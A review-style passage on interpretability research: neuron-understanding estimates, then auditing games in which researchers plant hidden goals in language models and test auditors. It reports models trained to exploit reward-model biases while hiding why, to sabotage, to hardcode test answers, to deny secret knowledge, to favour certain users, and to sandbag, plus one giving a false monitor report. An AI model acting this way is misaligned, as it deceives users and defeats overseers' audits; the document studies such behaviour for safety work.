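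The failure on AlgZoo counts mainly against claims that depend on having found everything in a model, such as the claim that it contains no deceptive mechanism. If researchers can't account for all the errors of a network with 432 parameters, they have no basis yet for saying they have accounted for everything in a model with a trillion. The failure barely affects less ambitious aims, such as catching harmful requests with a probe. Greenblatt thinks methods that start from a model's overall behaviour have a clearer route to being useful, because they don't depend on such complete success.

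## How much of a large network is understood: the 2026 dispute over neurons

Nobody claims to have explained a large language model completely, so researchers have tried to estimate what fraction they understand. In October 2026 two researchers gave figures that differ by a factor of at least 9,000. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in an open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Both figures are defensible because they measure different things.

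### Scoring explanations of neurons automatically

Cammarata had worked on an earlier attempt to count understood neurons. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. They described the method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. For each neuron, it had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
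2. A language model that saw only the explanation and some other passages predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token.
3. The team calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the explanation missed the weaker activation.

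Cammarata recalls that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. That measure required a correlation above 0.7, or about half of the variance explained, on a mixture of random passages and passages chosen because they activate the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, about 0.2 per cent of neurons passed.

An explainable neuron can still score low if GPT-4 writes a poor explanation or the simulating model applies a good one badly. The 1.7 per cent therefore measured only what one automatic procedure could explain in 2023, and a better procedure might explain more neurons.

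### Two famous examples, read again

Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons famous. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. A network could, for example, represent its concepts without overlap, along directions that are at right angles to one another but don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then look polysemantic without any superposition.

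Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, accepts that many neurons look polysemantic but disputes the explanation. The best-known case is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on the essay.

The other case is the circuit in which a car detector appears to spread its information across dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the dog neurons were storing the car information for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of dog neurons. He has never seen another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

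If he is right, the field has lost its standard example of superposition in a real vision network. Superposition would still be a real phenomenon, because Elhage and colleagues produced it in 2022 in tiny networks whose features they had chosen. But we don't yet know how much of it large networks contain.

Cammarata proposes an alternative he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

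The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones used coarser concepts instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. This is his best evidence, but it comes from image classifiers, and a language model has far more to store.

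An orderly history also doesn't guarantee a simple result. Predicting when the "iy" neuron will activate still requires a description that covers both the letters and the phrase.

### The audit behind the 90 per cent

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The unit in these audits is the neuron pole, meaning one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in older networks put out almost nothing below zero, so they had only one pole worth studying. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input *x*:

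activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*).

Here *g* and *u* are two lists of learned weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is nearly closed when *g* · *x* is well below zero. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as the second factor. If *g* · *x* is 3, for example, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* · *x* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* · *x* is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector, *w*, and adds the result to the model's running total, so positive and negative activations move that total in opposite directions.

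Describing the two poles separately is reasonable, but it raises the score. A neuron that detects one thing with positive activations and something unrelated with negative ones counts as two successes instead of one failure. If 90 per cent of poles have one main function, the share of neurons where both poles do could be from 80 to 90 per cent, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail.

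Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These are judgements rather than measurements against a fixed rule, and Cammarata is open about how much they depend on the judge. The share changes with how weak an activation the judge considers, because a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also depends on whether, for instance, the judge counts closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. When he examined some sets more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He included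 an overall number mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one, and he advises against optimising it.

Some of the apparent exceptions came from the tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool evaluated each activation using only the text before it. Cammarata then noticed that the neuron often activates when "boat" is the next word.

This is a fair correction, but it also shows how the estimate could drift upwards. A researcher who expects a neuron to make sense will look harder at the exceptions than at the successes, and with enough effort can make most pairs of concepts look related. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is a poor measure of three years' progress because the standard changed from a correlation threshold to a person's judgement, and the model and the unit changed too.

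### Testing the descriptions by prediction

A description that only sounds right should fail when used to predict what the neuron will do. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire ran such tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and published them in November. This Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts.

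Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, first tested how many activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This gives some justification for Cammarata's focus on strong activations.

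They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by their role. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways:

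- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description. Putting these values back into the network repaired 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

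The detection test is the easiest of these to pass. Random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a given neuron, so even a description that is much too broad could pass. The simulation test is better evidence because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. However, it covers only strong activations, and a simulation that can replace one neuron may not work for thousands at once, because errors in each layer carry over to the next.

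inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, keeping the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models.

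Explaining a single prediction in a larger model therefore means reading more neurons, even though they make up a smaller percentage of the total. The Goodfire percentage also leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. They kept about 7.8 per cent of the active expert neurons. When inneratom-ai includes the shared expert, the same procedure keeps about 18 per cent of all active neurons. Ranking all of them together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent. The same group has yet to report a direct test of the 90 per cent estimate, in which people or models label neurons.

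### Anthropic's study of what neurons contribute

Most studies of neurons, including OpenAI's, examine what makes them activate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, instead examines what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospels. In both contexts it contributes the word "John", for the program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its activations alone, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

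To read a neuron's output vector, the study used a method called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the idea as nudging the model's running total at one layer and recording how the final layer moves in response. Averaged over many prompts, the responses form a matrix, *J*, which represents that layer's typical influence on the output. If *U* is the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for each token, then

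*U* *J* *w*

gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest scores indicate which words the neuron promotes. For the neuron above, which activates negatively in these contexts, the relevant vector is −*w*.

Shone and Dunlap used the method to re-examine three objections to studying neurons. One is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Another is that the same direction may mean different things in different layers, making neurons hard to relate to one another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

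The critics' last objection is that a network spreads each fact over many neurons. The study's results partly support this, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read the fact from them.

The 1 per cent and Cammarata's 90-odd per cent measure different properties, so they aren't complements. Cammarata asks how many jobs a pole has across everything that activates it, while Shone and Dunlap ask whether a single contribution mixes concepts. The John neuron does well by Shone and Dunlap's measure, but it serves two unrelated facts, so someone applying Cammarata's measure strictly might say it has two jobs. Shone and Dunlap's result is still the stronger support for using neurons, because they tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and changing the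 outputs, rather than relying on how coherent a list of passages looks.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples usually detected harmful text more reliably than searches for keywords or similar passages, but trained classifiers mostly did better. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This is a respectable result for a tool that needs no training, and it fits an earlier finding from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that SAE features located concepts no better than ordinary neurons.

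### What the critics dispute

The essay drew far more attention than interpretability research usually gets. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire, as The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

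Other specialists were less impressed, and *Media Monitor* reports objections from three of them. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton, besides giving his figure of 0.01 per cent, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

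Potts made his first point before Goodfire and Anthropic published their measurements, which have weakened it somewhat. His other point is stronger. Labels for individual neurons don't explain how thousands of them work together, and explaining that was always the hard part. Older evidence also shows that explanations based on single neurons can leave out a lot. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is the kind of early architecture he blames for the confusion, but testing that would require running the same comparison on a current model.

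Nanda's verdict is reasonable if the question is what researchers can now do that they couldn't before. With readable neurons, they would not have to train a dictionary or wonder whether it reflects the original network. They would still have to find the neurons that matter for a given behaviour and work out how those neurons interact.

Cammarata has conceded part of this. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

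Hilton's standard comes from a different tradition, that of ARC, which wants explanations that yield numerical estimates of what a network will do. A list of neuron labels doesn't provide such estimates. Even AlgZoo's 432-parameter network remains unexplained by this standard, so one would expect Hilton to give a tiny figure for how much of the best models is understood.

### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be right

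Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons and therefore 884,736 poles, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records what happens when someone pushes each pole. If researchers had given about 796,000 of the poles a correct label describing one main function, they could say that they understood 90 per cent of the neurons, counted by pole.

Now suppose they test how much of the model's computation the labels explain. They predict every neuron's activations from its labels alone and run the model with the predictions in place of the real values. The model's loss is then 3.2, compared with 2.0 originally and 10.0 with all the neurons ablated. These losses are invented, but a result like this is plausible, since a label such as "the *Titanic*" leaves out the weak activations and most of the differences in strength.

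One way to express the result is to ask how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach a loss of 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the compute used to train it. Turning this round gives

share of compute matched = (original loss / new loss)^20.

| What the percentage counts | Calculation | Result |
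|---|---|---|
| Poles with a correct label | 796,000 / 884,736 | 90% |
| Loss recovered | (10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 2.0) | 85% |
| Training compute matched | (2.0 / 3.2)^20 | 0.008% |

All three figures describe the same set of labels. The last is so small because nearly all of a model's training compute goes into learning fine regularities, which short labels miss. Hilton may have reached his figure in another way, but this calculation resembles Greenblatt's proposal to measure how much of the optimisation an explanation accounts for.

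The small figure is also the one that is very sensitive to the exponent and the loss. If the exponent were −0.1 instead of −0.05, the labels would match 0.9 per cent of the compute, about a hundred times as much. If instead better labels brought the loss down to 2.2, the share would rise to 15 per cent. By the same rough rule, even the 2.9 per cent rise in loss in Goodfire's ablation test leaves a model equivalent to one trained with about 56 per cent of the compute.

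The 90 per cent figure is relevant to someone looking for a few neurons to use as a detector, while the smaller figures are relevant to someone trying to rule out a hidden mechanism.

### What a percentage understood has to specify

A reader can't interpret a figure of this kind, or compare it with another, without knowing four things.

- The unit. Researchers can count neurons, poles, individual contributions, circuits or parameters. Neurons are also only part of the model. In Qwen3-8B they account for about two-thirds of the parameters, and most of the rest belong to the attention heads. A model with a perfect label on every neuron would still have that part unexplained.
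- The weighting. A simple count treats a neuron that rarely matters like one that affects every sentence. If the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand had an unusually large effect on the output, the understood share of the computation would be well below the share of poles.
- The test. It matters which inputs the researchers use, what they compare the explanation with and whether they intervene on the network. OpenAI's share fell from 1.7 to 0.2 per cent with a change of test passages. A test against near misses, such as other shipwrecks for the *Titanic* neuron, would be harder than Goodfire's test against random text.
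- The standard of explanation. A label that names a topic asks much less of a researcher than a description that predicts each activation, and neither amounts to an account of how the weights produce the behaviour. The standard also has to include a rule for partial success. ARC's test of matching sampling gives a pass or a fail, so even a figure of 0.01 per cent needs some further rule to turn an incomplete explanation into a fraction.

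## Finding a hidden goal planted in a model

An auditing game tests whether researchers can find something wrong with a model. One team deliberately trains a flaw into a language model, and other people, who don't know what the flaw is, investigate the model and try to identify it. The result is better evidence of this ability than a count of the neurons researchers understand. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can check the investigators' answer, which is usually not possible in interpretability research.

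Researchers use the game as a proxy task because nobody can yet test whether auditors could find a dangerous goal that a powerful model had developed by accident.

### Four teams and one hidden goal

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted a goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was related to how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate some of a chatbot's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model has a bias that people don't share, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

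The hidden goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and describe how Marks and colleagues trained it. The first stage of training used synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, but others could do damage, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

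Marks and colleagues held back the other five biases as a check, and the model acted on those too, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than 47 separate habits. To win, the auditors had to find that goal, so noticing a single bias, such as the one about chocolate, was not enough.

Three of the four teams found the hidden goal. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* reports that two of them could use SAEs and quickly found features related to reward-model bias, which led them to the goal. The third team had no SAEs but could study the training data. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

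This result doesn't clearly show that interpretability helped, because the losing team lacked two kinds of access and the third team won without SAEs. To learn what each kind of access contributed, researchers would have to repeat the audit many times, changing one thing at a time. Human teams can't repeat it once they know the answer.

### Repeating the game with AI agents

AI agents can start each audit with no memory of the last one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the Marks model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the team ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If runs succeed independently,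 at least one of every four would find the goal 43 per cent of the time, so telling right answers from wrong ones was probably difficult too.

The team also built an agent that writes tests for a specified behaviour. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. A third agent used large numbers of conversations to look for unspecified problems and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the conversations it flagged.

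Bricken and colleagues developed the investigating agent on the same game they used to test it, so its scores may be too high. They concluded that both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. But the two overlapped. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the synthetic documents, but not with one trained on text without them.

If the texts used to label an SAE's features include articles about a study of reward-model bias, the labels will lead an auditor to the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE may be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. The SAEs in the original game had also been trained on such documents, so even the two quick wins are weak evidence for the value of access to internals alone.

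A developer auditing its own model would normally have the training data, so using it is fair. But the data in this game contained documents that described the flaw in plain English. A goal that developed by accident probably wouldn't be described so plainly in the training data.

### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate internals from training data with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*. Training adjusts both to minimise

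‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

An NLA, like an SAE, is scored on reconstruction, but it uses English text in place of a dictionary of features. The NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The formula does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting from that style.

For the audit, the team trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that contained none of the synthetic documents. They then varied which tools the auditing agent had and which training data it could search.

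| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Some runs found the goal |
| Early training text, including the synthetic documents | No reliable gain | No gain, because search alone did well |
| All the training data | No reliable gain | More runs found the goal |

The first row is the best evidence so far that reading a model's internals can reveal a hidden goal without help from the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting this to the other behaviours.

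The gain is still modest. The technology website Noqta (2026) reports that agents with the NLA found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of audits, compared with less than 3 per cent for the baselines. The NLA mainly helped the agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number they discovered.

Knowing where to look was a large part of the game's difficulty. Agents that could search only the early training text did better than agents that could search everything. Those with all the data assumed the flaw came from the later stages of training and looked mostly there, while those with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

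Two choices may have improved the NLA's results. The team applied it at a layer where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. This was reasonable because the old rules had been written with training data in mind, but the team checked the new rules mainly by comparing them with two authors' own judgements of 22 reports.

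An ordinary SAE may also contain useful information about a hidden goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a similar way to the original. In an SAE that was not trained on the synthetic documents, they found a feature that activated when the model exploited various biases. But the feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. Two black-box techniques that had sometimes revealed the original model's goal failed on the copy, so success can depend on details of how researchers train the model organism.

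### Can an auditor trust the descriptions?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can help reconstruct an activation without being true. They give the example of an activation described both as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false without lowering the score.

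Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured part of this problem by deleting individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims on a related subject still helped more than unrelated ones. For example, if the text is about a dynasty, an NLA might name a king from that dynasty the text never mentions. The team advises looking for themes that recur across descriptions and checking them by other methods.

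Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is least useful where people need it most. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme by changing the activation and seeing whether the model writes a different rhyme. They have a known answer for a hidden objective only if someone planted it. The objection is right about production models, but it makes the auditing game a more valuable test of the method. A false description can score well on reconstruction and still lead an auditor to the wrong goal, which counts as a failure in the game.

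### From one flaw to fourteen

A tool that works on the Marks model may succeed because of something peculiar to that model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested tools on three families of models, each trained to use knowledge that it denied having. One model, for example, wrote replies that made sense only if it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. They judged the tools by whether they helped an AI auditor guess the secret. The best tool in every setting was prefilling, a black-box technique in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

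White-box methods, which use a model's internals, could sometimes find secrets of this kind too. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models that, unlike NLAs, are trained to answer a researcher's questions about another model's activations. One identified a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never state.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) expanded this kind of test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

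Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly not to confess. Without that training, the models that learned from documents confessed about 51 per cent of the time on test prompts, and those that learned from conversations about 9 per cent, according to the team's March 2026 summary.

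The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. It submitted up to ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits per model for each of 13 set-ups. The table shows the best and worst results, along with the result for chat alone.

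| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6 |
| None | Black-box | 35.5 |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 |

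The leading tool succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Given its overall average, it must have succeeded in only about 31 per cent of audits on the models trained on conversations. The tool relies on continuing raw text, which is close to what a model does when it trains on documents, so it may be especially good at detecting that kind of training.

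White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. On those models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9 per cent across five such tools, compared with 40.2 per cent with chat alone. On the models trained on conversations with the weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. On the two groups with the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

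Individual cases show the same pattern. In one group of models sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to 8, and an activation oracle to 14, but two black-box tools each reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. A black-box tool exposed this favouritism in almost every run on two versions of the model, because when the model was asked to write a user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

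### Why useful evidence often went unused

These scores depend on both how good the tool was and how well a particular agent used it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also checked the tools' output separately and found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence in it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

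The gap also affected black-box tools. In two-thirds of runs, agents given the basic text-continuation tool never used it. It became the best tool on the benchmark only when another model generated a varied set of prompts for it.

A stronger agent, or more help in using white-box tools, might therefore change the ranking. A commenter on the *AuditBench* post argued that researchers have tried few of the possible white-box methods, but accepted that the result is still evidence against looking for new ones. Both points seem right. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The case for white-box methods is strongest for flaws like this, which are hard to detect from a model's behaviour, but AuditBench includes many flaws that show up in conversation.

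### Counting false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and the agent, unlike a real auditor, knows there is something to find. The benchmark allows ten guesses and includes no normal models, so it can't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models have a hidden goal, and an auditor detects 60 per cent of those but also flags 20 per cent of normal models. The auditor will flag 3 models with a hidden goal and 19 normal ones, so about six in seven of the flagged models will be normal.

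In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included normal models in a blind game at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two that had no such training. An automated agent held thousands of test conversations with the models and reported on them. A human auditor used the reports and a selection of the conversations to classify all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. The auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each normal model.

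The normal models still raised suspicion. One had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, which would have required further investigation in a real audit. Two normal models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all normal models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both.

The automated agent alone identified only one saboteur. It had flagged individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence by averaging scores over thousands of conversations. The person found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so a model that concealed its goal would be a harder test. The audit relied on behaviour and written reasoning, so it is better evidence for auditing in general than for interpretability.

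Another partial remedy is to tell the auditor that the model may be normal. The AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gets this warning, but it is also told to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which could encourage false accusations. A benchmark would need to include many normal models and report how often auditors clear them.

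### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find because researchers usually add them by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave a concentrated trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by comparing a model's weights with those of a reference model and keeping only the main direction of change. A flaw that developed gradually, alongside everything else the model learned, might be spread much more widely. An auditor might also have no clean version of the model for comparison.

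Some tests give the auditor still more help. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found features whose most activating texts named the dessert, but they did so by comparing the model's responses on prompts chosen to bring out the objective with its responses on ordinary prompts. An auditor who knew which prompts to choose would already know much about the objective.

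Some planted flaws may be harder to find than they should be because the training didn't fully work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of whether 13 AuditBench models showed their documented behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only 7 passed. The paper's new method worked on all 7, but these were the models whose flaws were clearest. AuditBench's main results come from its larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained model did.

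Training can also damage a model in ways that affect how well the tools work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small model organisms trained in different ways. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate activations favour, worked better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A damaged organism can therefore make a tool look worse than it would on a healthy model. Organisms trained on synthetic documents can instead make a tool look better, because traces of the flaw appeared in their activations even on unrelated text.

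Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that measured only whether the planted behaviour was present. In the revised AuditBench paper, the team also checked for side effects and found that about a fifth of sampled conversations contained a made-up user message at the end of the model's answer. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4 per cent of the original model's ability to follow instructions. These checks are useful, but they can't establish that a planted flaw resembles one that nobody intended.

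Defenders of auditing games accept most of these limits. Bricken and colleagues say that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but point out that researchers need a known answer to measure what an audit misses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues don't know which kind of training produces models most like future ones, so they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. Anthropic has also committed to testing its own audits.

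This is a good defence of using the games to reject weak tools. If a tool can't find a planted flaw, its failure to find one in a real model is hardly reassuring. Success is harder to interpret because it may depend on traces that only planted flaws leave.

Some of the tools have also been useful on real models, which is the best reply to this concern. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Nobody had planted this flaw, and reading the model's internals helped to find its cause, but the researchers already knew from its answers that something was wrong.

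## Two laboratories change how they judge their own research

Auditing games test whether a method helps someone find a known flaw, regardless of how much of the network it explains. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that completely reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer its main aim. The team had decided to judge most of its work by tasks like auditing games. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later.

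### Real goals and stand-in tasks

The Google DeepMind team wants to help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The team had hoped to help by understanding networks completely, but says disappointment with this work is one reason for the change. The error in SAE reconstructions showed no sign of going away, and backup mechanisms made ablations hard to interpret. Newer models also use tools and reason at length, so there is much more to reverse-engineer.

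The other main reason is that models have become more rewarding to study. Researchers had long predicted that models would behave differently when they recognised a test, but had seen only minor signs of this before 2025. They could then work on such behaviour directly.

Under the new approach, a project needs a "North Star", which is a goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. This goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it yet. The project therefore also needs a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. The team gives these examples:

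| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Stop models acting differently when someone tests them | Take a current model that does this and suppress the effect |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful AI systems | Find a goal that other researchers planted in a model |
| Detect deception in future AI systems | Catch current models lying in natural settings, such as when asked whether they faked a test |
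| Control what a model learns when developers can't remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data that always contains the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

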